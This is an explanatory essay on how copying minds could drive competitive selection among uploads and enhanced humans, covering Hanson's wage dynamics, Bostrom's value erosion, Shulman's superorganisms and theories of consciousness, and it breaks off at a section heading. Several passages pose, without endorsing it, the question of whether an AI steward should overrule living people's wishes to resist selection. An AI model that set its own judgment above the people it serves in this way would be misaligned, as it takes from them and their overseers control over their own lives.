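# Competitive selection among uploaded and enhanced people, and whether a steward should resist it

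## What would it mean for uploads and enhanced people to evolve under a steward?

Competitive selection among uploaded and enhanced people is a hypothetical process in which the kinds of people who multiply fastest come to dominate the population. It would require technology that does not exist yet, chiefly software that runs a human mind and that its owner can copy like a file. Economists and philosophers have written about the idea since the 1990s. Many of them worry that the traits that help people multiply, such as an appetite for work or an eagerness to copy oneself, would crowd out leisure, play and perhaps conscious experience. A lasting loss of this kind, caused by competition rather than by anyone's choice, is called value erosion.

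A second problem arises if a steward, meaning a very capable AI, governs on behalf of these people and their descendants and follows the wishes of each generation in turn. Selection changes people over the generations, and their wishes change too. What should the steward do if it can see this happening and the people it serves do not mind?

### Uploads, copies and enhanced humans

An upload is a person's mind in the form of software, which engineers would build from a detailed scan of the brain. Some authors call it an "emulation", or "em". In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes how to make one. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, change state as they act on one another. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the resulting model on a computer.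 They wouldn't need to understand how the brain as a whole thinks. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in.

An upload has to work for the same reasons as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was gone.

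In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) is fairly confident that an upload would be conscious, but less sure that it would be the same person. Suppose tiny devices replaced a brain's neurons one at a time, each so perfectly that behaviour never changed. If this ended consciousness, it would have to vanish with a single neuron or fade while the person kept insisting that nothing was different, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Identity is harder because a scan might leave the brain intact. BioDave would then walk out of the clinic while DigiDave woke up in the computer, and it seems natural to say that Dave survived as BioDave. It is unclear why destroying the brain would make DigiDave Dave instead. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive the destructive procedure, but would hesitate before undergoing it. Selection can proceed without an answer to either question, though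 the answers matter for what it might destroy. An upload that works and orders copies as Dave would will multiply at the same rate whether or not it is Dave, and whether or not it feels anything.

Nobody has uploaded even a fly, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* after a run of viral videos. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. One of the newest, from September 2026, covers the roughly 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who worked on it at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". By Zanichelli and colleagues' count, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Still, wiring alone captures a surprising amount of a fly's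 behaviour. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the map of a female fly into an untrained network of 172,433 simple model neurons and joined it to a simulated body by two fixed rules. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18% when they shuffled each neuron's partners and kept its number of connections. In a separate test, however, the signal for an escape jump did not reach the last motor neuron until they added, by hand, an electrical link that the map does not record. The company Eon Systems announced an "uploaded" fly early in 2026, but its head of engineering then conceded, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was "not a full blown copy". The number of neurons is no longer the obstacle. In *CerebroSim*,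 Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer, but they derived its wiring from MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so the model does not contain any person's memories.

If uploads do arrive, copying one will resemble having a child in some ways. Hanson's upload weighs what the copy would cost, what sort of life it could afford and how much she would like another of herself around. But copying is much faster. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity and longer to learn a trade, while a copy can start work at once with all the skills of the original. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) says an upload population could double in days or less. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who makes a copy. The original keeps the painting, the spouse and the job, and the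 copy remembers all of them but has to start over without them. How fast uploads reproduce then depends on who will pay for copies and who will try to stop them. Hanson also expects copying to lower wages a lot.

A copy is also more like its original than a child is like its parents. A child gets half of each parent's genes and may or may not absorb what the parents teach, whereas a copy starts with the original's whole mind, including its tastes and convictions, and begins to differ only as the two lead separate lives.

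Enhanced humans are a nearer prospect than uploads. They are biological people whose abilities or motives have been altered by genetic, medical or other technical means. Choosing among embryos is a mild form of enhancement, and editing a gene to make drudgery pleasant would be an extreme one. Since enhanced people still reproduce by having babies, an enhancement matters to selection only if it reaches their children, either through the genes or because parents who had the treatment tend to buy it for them too.

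### How values can come under selection

Selection changes a population when some heritable types leave more copies or offspring than others. For this to happen, members of the population must differ, offspring must resemble their parents in those differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Genes meet these conditions, but other things can too.

Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. Laws and institutions are part of that environment, so a tax on copies changes the fitness of people who love making them, even if their character stays the same. Small differences in fitness add up. A type that starts at 1% of a population and multiplies 2% faster per generation than everyone else will make up half the population after about 230 generations. Bostrom distinguishes two ways a type can be outcompeted: it may run out of resources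 and die out, or it may survive without declining in number while its share of the population and of total wealth keeps shrinking.

Hanson uses "values" to mean preferences, desires and moral convictions of every kind. These vary from person to person and affect how many children people have. His example is the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose families averaged nine children for a century. Values are less reliably inherited, because children pick up ideas from friends and teachers, and many leave their parents' faith. Hanson replies that openness to other people's ideas can itself run in families, so lineages whose children resist outside influence would eventually become more common.

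This may be right for ordinary humans, but it has not happened yet on a large scale. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and hardly anyone does. Human wants evolved in surroundings that have since changed, and evolution has not caught up. Hanson's reply is hardly necessary for uploads, because the weak link mostly disappears when a copy shares the original's traits, such as being unable to bear idleness.

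### The farmers who displaced the foragers

Competition can replace one way of life with another, as Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* illustrates with the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger. As populations grew, farmers and foragers came into conflict over land, and the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years almost everyone alive was a farmer. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers whose land they took. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because Stone Age people had no way to decide for the species, and a band whose neighbours were multiplying on grain had few good options.

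Assadi offers this story only as a plausible outline, and he concedes in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that there are no memoirs of reluctant farmers. The story also involves more than selection. Foragers who died out left fewer descendants, which is selection in the strict sense, but foragers who took up farming were changing their habits under pressure. Uploads would face both processes. Rivals could outnumber an upload who valued leisure, or she could edit out her taste for leisure to keep up, and the population would end up looking much the same either way.

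Assadi calls the general pattern an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors moves the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". The definition excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, like elections or a regulated market. It also excludes a compromise that leaves every party a little unhappy, if the powerful actors of the time could have bargained their way to it. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Farming led in time to writing and medicine, and a forager who could have seen all of it might have voted for it. A future qualifies as long as the people who held power before the competition began could not steer the outcome, and the world ended up persistently and significantly different as a result.

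### From a welcome to a worry

Hanson saw little need to resist selection among uploads. He expected total wealth to rise, and advised that if governments had to intervene, they should tax copies. He also argued that the many poor copies would have little to complain about, since anyone who makes copies evidently prefers many poorer selves to a single rich one. But his paper assumes, as its title states, that uploads come before human-level AI. In a world with a steward, the AI comes first, so parts of Hanson's economics may not carry over.

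Ten years later Bostrom asked whether anything valuable would survive the same mechanism. He challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing things like minds, language and culture because it has done so in the past. He described futures in which minds give up their pleasures, or consciousness itself, because these no longer help them compete. He did not predict such futures, but argued that if the future favours minds that give up such things, humanity can avoid that outcome only by taking charge of its own evolution. This would require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. In 2020 Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, wrote about this danger as "value erosion". Assadi uses the term for cases where competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. He thinks it plausible that this is among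 the gravest risks, and also plausible that trying to prevent it would be hopeless or itself dangerous.

### Content descendants

Assadi also gives reasons to think that advanced AI could keep a civilisation's values from changing. Values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system need not age and can check its stored goals for errors, and if the goals drift, someone can restore an earlier version. If some group of humans had once decided what those goals should be, Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future.

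A steward instructed to do what people want has trouble with competitive selection, because selection changes who those people are. Suppose some of the first uploads like long dinners, others would rather work through them, and all may copy themselves as they please. The second group earns slightly more and buys slightly more copies each round, until almost nobody has long dinners, though no one has forced anyone. When the steward then asks people what they want, they say that they are happy, that long dinners sound tedious, and that it should leave the copying rules alone.

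The first generation would have judged the outcome differently from the people who end up living in it. Assadi takes the earlier standpoint and asks whether people would have chosen the outcome beforehand. He also thinks it a "reasonable bet" that the inhabitants of almost any future will find it a reasonable way for things to be. With uploads, some of the first generation may still be there to object, since backups would make them close to immortal. But they would be a few people among billions, and a steward that counted everyone's view equally would give their objections very little weight.

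If the steward does what the majority asks, selection has in effect determined its instructions. To refuse, the steward would have to overrule living people about how they live and whom they bring into existence, because of what a much smaller number of people once wanted.

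## Why would copying minds bring selection back, and how fast would it act?

Among ordinary humans, selection on values is too slow to keep up with a changing world. Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would make it fast enough to matter again. He began with one upload's decision whether to make a copy and concluded that copies of a few people would come to make up almost the entire population.

### From one willing lawyer to a population of copies

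Suppose Hanson's contract lawyer does not care either way about having more of herself around, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends partly on money. The copy's wages, plus interest on whatever it starts out with, have to cover the lowest standard of living she would accept. If wages are well above that, the copy does not need a gift to start it off, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and still find life worthwhile while it repays the loan.

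Suppose a day of contract law pays $100 and an upload's hardware rents for $20 a day. Most lawyers would not want a copy of themselves to live on less than $60 a day, but one would accept $25. Every copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage falls. At $60 the others stop copying themselves, and below that they start to leave the trade. The lawyer who would accept $25 keeps copying herself until the wage falls to that level. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share of them are copies of her.

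The wage falls to the lowest minimum that any upload in the trade will accept, however high the average minimum is. Hanson admits that most uploads might refuse to reason this way, but a few who do are enough to set the wage, as long as nobody stops them by force and there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. He sees exceptions in trades that depend on fresh ideas, which would suffer if everyone in them thought alike, and in some families of copies, which might decide centrally how many to make in order to protect their price. He uses contract law as his example because a large number of standardised workers could share a reputation there.

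Wages could stop falling at either of two points. One is subsistence level, where an upload's income just covers the cost of staying switched on and doing the job. The other comes earlier, if no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence, so if values stayed fixed, the population explosion would end early. But everyone who joins the population is a copy of somebody who accepted the wage at the time. As it drops, the people still copying are those who value life even when it is hard. (Whether they would be right to is a separate matter.)

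Lenders would speed up selection by picking the likely winners in advance, whereas ordinary evolution has to wait for the less fit to fail. Lenders who finance copies want to be repaid, and the safest borrowers are capable people with few demands and pliable values. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point in a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. If employers copy only a hand-picked few, he asked, why wouldn't they choose the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life"? Caplan was objecting to Hanson's picture of uploads with recognisably human lives. His objection seems right, and it also strengthens the case that selection would be severe.

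If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an existing upload, latecomers will struggle to enter the market. Hanson imagines billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads filling almost every job. He expects values to change very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards, because once copies of the most willing founders have filled the market, nobody more willing is left to copy. Values can then shift only as fast as individual uploads change with age, adapt to extreme circumstances or are deliberately modified.

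### What wins in the long run

Hanson expects selection to favour the values that bring an upload's lineage, meaning the upload and all its copies, the best long-term return on everything it spends, including copies, training and rest. Copies cost money, and a lineage has to pay for them from what it earns and saves, so the eventual winners need not be the uploads who copy most or those who can live on least. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind. Those who copy wildly because they like the company become more numerous for a while, but end up with a smaller share of both the wealth and the population. An evening off survives only if it improves the next day's work by more than it costs.

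Hanson took the underlying theory from economics. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population whose size depends on its members' choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. These people also follow the golden rule of saving, which Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains as the savings rate that gives the highest steady consumption across generations. A lineage that saves less leaves its descendants with too little capital, and one that saves more gives up consumption without ever gaining enough to make up for it. People who follow the rule act as if every later generation's welfare counted as much as their own.

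Selection in the model produces people who save for their descendants, which is a more appealing character than the word "Malthusian" suggests. But Collins notes that savings rates in rich Western countries are far below the golden rule, so either the model omits something important or humans are a long way from its equilibrium. Uploads might reach that equilibrium much sooner because their copies are faithful and their generations are short.

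Hanson also expects selection to change how people feel about death. Suppose a new copy has one chance in ten of earning a fortune, and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make the copy because they would see the likely outcome as death. Others would see it as something like being too drunk to remember a party, and if the fortune is large enough, their lineages will grow faster.

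*Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) summarizes a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley about which investors win out when reproduction is asexual, as copying is. The winners are as patient as possible, hold the most accurate beliefs and have logarithmic utility, which means that they value every doubling of their wealth equally. For a lineage with these preferences, going from one copy to two is as good as going from a thousand to two thousand, and losing everything is infinitely bad. It will therefore accept many small, independent risks to individual copies, but will never stake all of them on one venture.

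### How fast a small advantage spreads

The speed of selection follows from a short formula. Suppose type A multiplies by a factor wA in each round of copying and type B by a factor wB. Then:

odds of A against B after n rounds = starting odds × (wA/wB)ⁿ

Only the ratio of the two factors matters, so A can take over while both types are growing, or while both are shrinking. If A starts out as one person in a million and multiplies 1% faster than B, it makes up half the population once 1.01ⁿ reaches a million, which takes about 1,390 rounds. With a round every day, that is less than four years. With human generations of 25 years it is about 35,000 years, roughly three times as long as people have been farming. Larger advantages shorten the wait a great deal:

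| A's advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to half | At one round a day | At 25 years a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 3.8 years | 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | 5 months | 3,600 years |
| 100% | 20 | 20 days | 500 years |

For most of this time an observer would notice very little. In the 1% case, with a round a day, A would make up about 0.14% of the population after two years. It passes 1% at around round 930, then needs only about 460 more rounds to reach half and another 460 to reach 99%.

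Selection may run slower than one round a day, because copies need hardware to run on. Bostrom's doubling time of days or less describes how fast software can multiply when nothing else limits it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that an upload economy would double every month. Caplan dismissed this as fantastic. He pointed out that zoning rules alone could slow factory construction, and so could shortages of natural resources and good locations. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

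Caplan's bottlenecks would slow population growth more than they would slow selection. Even if the number of machines never changed, a copy of one upload could replace another that fell behind on its rent. A round would then last about as long as a lease. With monthly leases and a 1% advantage, A would take about 116 years to grow from one in a million to half the population. That is slow for software, but people alive at the start might live to see it, especially if they had uploaded.

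The formula assumes that A's advantage stays constant and that copies of A remain A. The first assumption often fails, because the millionth contract lawyer is worth less to clients than the first. The formula also describes only the spread of a type that already exists. It therefore fits the first stage of Hanson's story, when the market selects among the people who happened to upload, better than the later stage, when further change requires new traits.

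### Copies that would die for one another

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that the winners would be superorganisms rather than the individual uploads considered so far. A superorganism here is a group of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its main advantage is that it can delete members freely.

People work best when they are rested and interested, but they spend most of the day in other states. A superorganism could save a worker's state at their sharpest, start a fresh copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done, freeing the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers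 as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Uploads who cared about their own survival would try to escape either arrangement.

Deletion would also keep members loyal to the group. Copies normally become less alike as they have different experiences, but members who agreed to deletion after a short period of work would have no time to change their minds. A superorganism could therefore produce any number of workers with the same tested motives, who could cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements.

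Shulman argues that these advantages lead to dominance through the labour market Hanson describes. Where competition has pushed wages down to the rent on an upload's hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets a lineage bid the rent up beyond what its rivals can pay. Self-concerned uploads who depend on wages then cannot afford the hardware they run on. If twice the output meant twice the copies, the last row of the table would apply, and twenty rounds would be enough. The psychology this requires is not very unusual either. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

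Hanson disagreed in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that strong loyalty is common in small units, such as a single body or a work team, and much weaker in nations and species, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. A superorganism that keeps returning to one template would also have trouble innovating. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, and the template that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. He thinks ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of Shulman's gains much more easily. An upload could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer support itself. Such agreements would select for people who accept those terms peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a group.

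Hanson's reply is convincing against superorganisms that span a civilisation, which Shulman thought possible. It is weaker against the claim that selection would make people more willing to die, because his own contracts favour people who can face their copies' deletion calmly. The two mainly disagree about how large the loyal groups would be. Unlike loyalty, a contract needs somebody to enforce it when a copy changes its mind on the last day, so superorganisms would have an advantage where courts are weak. A steward that enforced contracts reliably would remove much of that advantage, but it would have to decide whether to enforce a contract that ends in somebody's deletion.

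### If AI does the work

Hanson's lawyer and Shulman's work teams both need customers who will pay for an upload's labour, so Hanson's premise that uploads come before human-level AI is crucial. He wrote that if people owned loyal AIs of human ability instead, there would be "hardly any point in working, unless for the pleasure of it". He expected the upload era to end once such AI became affordable, and found it hard to say what would follow.

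AI will probably come before uploads. In an interview for Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson expected the technologies needed for uploads to be ready within roughly a century. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s if all goes well, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Current models have serious gaps. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that Eon Systems' virtual fly cannot form memories. An upload with that limitation could not learn a new trade. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI able to do all human work will probably arrive within five to ten years. Even with its help, uploading would probably take at least another year, because neurons take months to grow in the laboratory and researchers would have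 to scan and test a mouse before risking a person.

The same post estimates that running one upload at human speed would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent and cost roughly $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior human professional. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads, even if they did nothing else. These costs might fall a long way, since by one estimate in the post the brain's useful work needs only about a thousandth as much computation as a detailed simulation. But uploads would have to compete with AI for the same chips. The hardware for one upload could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, so its owner would have little reason to rent it to the contract lawyer, even if she were willing to work for $25 a day.

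Cheaper chips would not necessarily rescue her. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, explains why AI that can do every job might push human wages below the cost of staying alive. The analysis starts with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds, or a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, extra labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. If a is 0.6, for example, ten times as much labour cuts the wage by 60%.

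AI could both work in factories and build them, and if labour and capital grew at the same rate, the wage might hold steady. But some inputs, such as land and energy, are limited. Suppose they account for a tenth of production, so that a and b add up to 0.9. Then each tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers the wage by about a fifth. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it may for many years. He doubts it can forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years.

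In an economy that has only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because people would starve and the shortage of labour would push wages up again. AI workers remove this floor because they can keep working as long as their wages cover their running costs, which may be much lower. Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He was writing about biological humans, but an upload that needs more computing power than an AI for the same work is in the same position. Barnett is still fairly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity instead of wages.

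If he is right, uploads who like hard work would no longer earn enough to pay for copies of themselves. An upload could work sixteen hours a day and still not cover her rent, so selection for productivity would become much weaker. It would persist in jobs where customers insist on a human being. Hanson's argument would apply there on a small scale, and the most willing uploads would copy themselves until the wage fell to their minimum.

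Copies would still cost money, though, and people would still have some, so selection would act on what they do with it. Blume and Easley's result applies directly, because it is about investors and does not require anyone to work. Two lineages might start with equal fortunes and each earn 5% a year, with one spending 3% of its wealth annually on itself and the other 1%. After about 240 years, the thriftier lineage would own 99% of their combined wealth and could afford 99 times as many copies, even if neither had ever worked. This kind of selection works against expensive pleasures but not against leisure that costs nothing.

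Public support could produce much faster selection. Bostrom pointed out that a programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt if uploads could copy themselves freely. Suppose the payments begin at a thousandth of the economy's output, and one upload in a million doubles its numbers every week while the rest make no copies. After twenty weeks the copiers are half the population, and after thirty the payments exceed everything the economy produces. If output doubled every month, the payments would overtake it after about thirty-nine weeks instead. Expanding into space would not solve the problem because, as Bostrom notes, resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed even at the speed of light, while a population of copies can grow exponentially.

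Paying every copy a public income would also reverse Hanson's conclusion about the long run. He expected reckless copiers to lose because they would have to pay for their copies. If the public pays instead, reckless copiers win for as long as the money lasts, and the fittest upload is the one most eager to copy itself. If each copy also had a vote, a lineage of a million like-minded copies would have a million votes on the size of the income.

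## What might selection remove from such lives?

In Hanson's economy the competing types differ mainly in their tastes, such as how much they want to work, save or copy themselves. But uploads are software, so they could also change how their minds are built, and one that dropped a part that was expensive to run could undercut one that kept it. Bostrom describes two ways this might end. In one, minds hand over their functions to outside services until nobody conscious is left. In the other, conscious workers remain but have given up play, love and art. He calls the losers in both cases "eudaemonic agents", meaning those that keep conscious experience and activities they enjoy for their own sake.

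### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

In the first scenario, engineers learn to isolate a single ability of an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic, and connect it to parts of other minds. These modules work together best if they follow a common standard, so standardised ones earn more and spread. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts better than she could. Later she might rent a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to run her life according to her goals. She can refuse all of this, but doing everything herself is less efficient, and uploads who use the modules will gradually outcompete her.

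An upload pays rent on the hardware for every part of her mind that she keeps running, so whenever she hires a service, she has a reason to switch off the part it replaces. Each step looks harmless, since people already leave long division to calculators without feeling diminished. After enough steps, though, she may be reduced to a list of goals, a bank balance and some contracts.

There might be nobody conscious in a world like that. Bostrom compares it to large organisations. A multinational company is extremely complex, but people don't usually think it feels anything beyond what its employees feel, and they close down useless companies without remorse. A society of modules might be like a company with no employees. It could be rich and technically brilliant, but there would be nobody to benefit. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are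 conscious and their welfare matters.

He admits outsourcing may stop much earlier. If a language module works well only with the arithmetic and executive modules that grew up alongside it, the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to count on this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains, which can't copy their parts at will or send large amounts of data directly to one another. The scenario also doesn't require small modules, since vast colonies of them, or single minds about as complex as a human's but structured very differently, could displace people too.

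### The virus that lost its genes

Selection strips away functions that the surroundings supply, and biologists have observed this in a test tube. *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) describes an experiment on the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, this molecule must carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers supplied the finished enzyme and the chemical building blocks, let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, and moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times and gradually cut the interval to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

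After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length and was replicating 15 times as fast as the original. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gives the lengths as 3,600 units at the start and 550 at the end. The full molecule is actually 4,217 units long, according to *Viruses and Evolution*. That article gives the final length as 218, but that is the length of a different small RNA that the same laboratory sequenced later.

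The enzyme in the tube supplied a function for the RNA, as the rented arithmetic module does for the upload. The RNA no longer needed its own instructions for that function, and molecules that happened to lose them multiplied faster. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the final molecule had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme must recognise before it starts copying. The crucial question for minds, which an experiment on RNA can't settle, is whether consciousness is more like those genes or more like the recognition sequence.

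It also can't show that competition generally makes things simpler. The RNA shrank because the experimenters selected only for speed, and a shorter molecule takes less time to copy. When Levisohn and Spiegelman made one of the building blocks scarce, they got a variant that multiplied 56% faster under the shortage than one selected without it, though both were about the same length. Another variant became resistant to a chemical that interferes with copying. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022), an RNA that carried the instructions for its own copying enzyme diversified over a long experiment into several coexisting lineages. Some were hosts, which made the enzyme, and others were parasites that used it.

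Molecular parasites arise when a self-copying molecule loses a function and relies on its neighbours for it. According to *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, they can endanger the whole system unless something like a cell wall limits their spread. An economy of modules would be sturdier, because an upload who pays for arithmetic gives the supplier a reason to keep providing it. That makes the outsourcing scenario more worrying, since outsourcing could continue even if every upload did it.

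The viral RNA lost its genes through copying errors, but software can be copied practically without error, so an upload's abilities would not decay by accident. Somebody would have to decide to remove a part of the upload, but they might do so only to lower a hardware bill, and might not know what else that part did.

### Does experience come with intelligence?

Selection acts on what a mind does and on the resources it needs to run. If experience affected neither, selection could not act on it directly, and experience would last or disappear depending on which designs won for other reasons. If experience does something useful, it is safe only until a process without experience can do the same job with fewer resources. It would be secure in the long run only if no mind could do the job without it.

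The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic on the character of its AI model Claude, gives arguments on both sides in Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition*. On the hopeful side, if consciousness plays an important part in human psychology, it evolved because it helped brains solve certain problems, and other intelligent minds will face similar ones. Consciousness may be closely tied to having a detailed model of oneself and tracking one's own mental states. Carlsmith expects capable AI systems to have such a model, and a competitive upload could hardly plan ahead without one. He also finds it hard to believe that consciousness has no effects, because people talk about it and something must cause them to.

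On the other side, human consciousness may be only one solution among many, just as some animals fly without feathers. It may even be a by-product that solves nothing. Carlsmith also imagines someone who doesn't understand flight building a winged machine that looks a lot like a bird but probably won't fly. Similarly, a mind with many of the features that accompany consciousness in humans may lack the one needed for consciousness.

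Carlsmith was talking about AI systems that engineers build from scratch. Uploads have a better start because they reproduce a brain that was already conscious. His comparison applies to them later, when they begin to alter themselves. They would then be like mechanics who remove parts from a working aircraft to save weight, without knowing which parts keep it in the air. The mechanics would notice a crash, but an upload that lost consciousness might keep working and satisfy its clients at a lower price.

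Chalmers's argument that uploads would be conscious doesn't cover these alterations. It depends on each artificial part doing exactly what the old one did, so that the person's behaviour and reports never change. Outsourcing replaces some parts with ones that work differently and leaves others out. It also makes an upload's reports less trustworthy. If she uses a language module to speak for her, it may go on describing a rich inner life because people like to hear it, whether or not she still has one. Nobody could check with an instrument either, because, as Chalmers points out, no "consciousness meter" exists.

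The human brain offers some evidence about what experience is for. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when pressed to guess, they can point to objects there far more often than they would by chance. This condition, called blindsight, suggests that a brain can process a fair amount of visual information without experience. But blindsight is much cruder than ordinary vision, and patients seldom use the information unless somebody asks them to guess. So experience, or something that normally accompanies it, seems to help humans. This is weak evidence about minds that engineers can redesign, because a redesigned mind might get the same help in another way.

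### What the main theories predict

The effect of selection on consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Global workspace theory holds that the brain contains many specialised unconscious processes, and that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them at once. The broadcast is most useful for new problems that no single process can solve. It matters much less for practised routines, which is why people can drive a familiar road and remember nothing of it. If the theory is right, a mind that had to cope with surprises would probably keep its workspace, and therefore its consciousness, while one that repeated a single task might do without. Modules that only exchanged orders and invoices would not share a workspace. A colony of them might develop one, though, and could then be a single conscious mind in place of thousands of people.

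According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Somebody in pain is conscious of it because her brain also registers, in some form, that she is in pain. On this view, experience would last as long as self-monitoring helped minds compete, which supports Carlsmith's hopeful case. It often does help, since a worker who notices that she is confused will stop and check. But an upload could also outsource this monitoring. If another module inspected her work and replaced her with a fresh copy whenever the quality dropped, she would have less need to notice anything about herself.

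Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, whatever program the system runs. Its proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation of a brain. If they are right, uploads on such computers would have lost their consciousness when they were scanned, before selection could remove it. Computers wired more like brains might support conscious uploads, but both kinds of upload would behave identically, so customers would choose whichever was cheaper. The view that only living tissue can be conscious, which Chalmers rejects, also implies that consciousness is lost at uploading.

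Illusionists think the brain represents its own workings in a simplified way that misleads people into believing they have private inner qualities that no physical description could capture. If they are right, there are no such qualities for selection to destroy. Selection could still remove the things people have in mind when they call someone conscious, such as wanting something, minding pain or having a point of view.

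Carlsmith compares this kind of view to the modern understanding of life. A self-copying pattern in a computer program has some features of living things and lacks others, and beyond those features there is no hidden fact about whether it is really alive. If consciousness is similar, a heavily outsourced upload might be a borderline case. He finds this hard to accept, because it seems to leave out the person looking through his eyes. He also thinks the issue would still matter, because people who care about conscious beings would have to decide which borderline minds to care about, and no experiment could settle that.

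An upload that copies a brain faithfully is probably conscious if either global workspace or higher-order theories are right, so the risk of losing consciousness comes from later redesign. Experience seems most secure in minds that must understand themselves to solve new problems, and least secure in minds that do only repetitive work, which competition might produce in great numbers. Selection could favor removing experience even if this saved few resources, because a 1% advantage compounds over many rounds of copying. Observers might have no way to tell what had changed.

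### All work and no play

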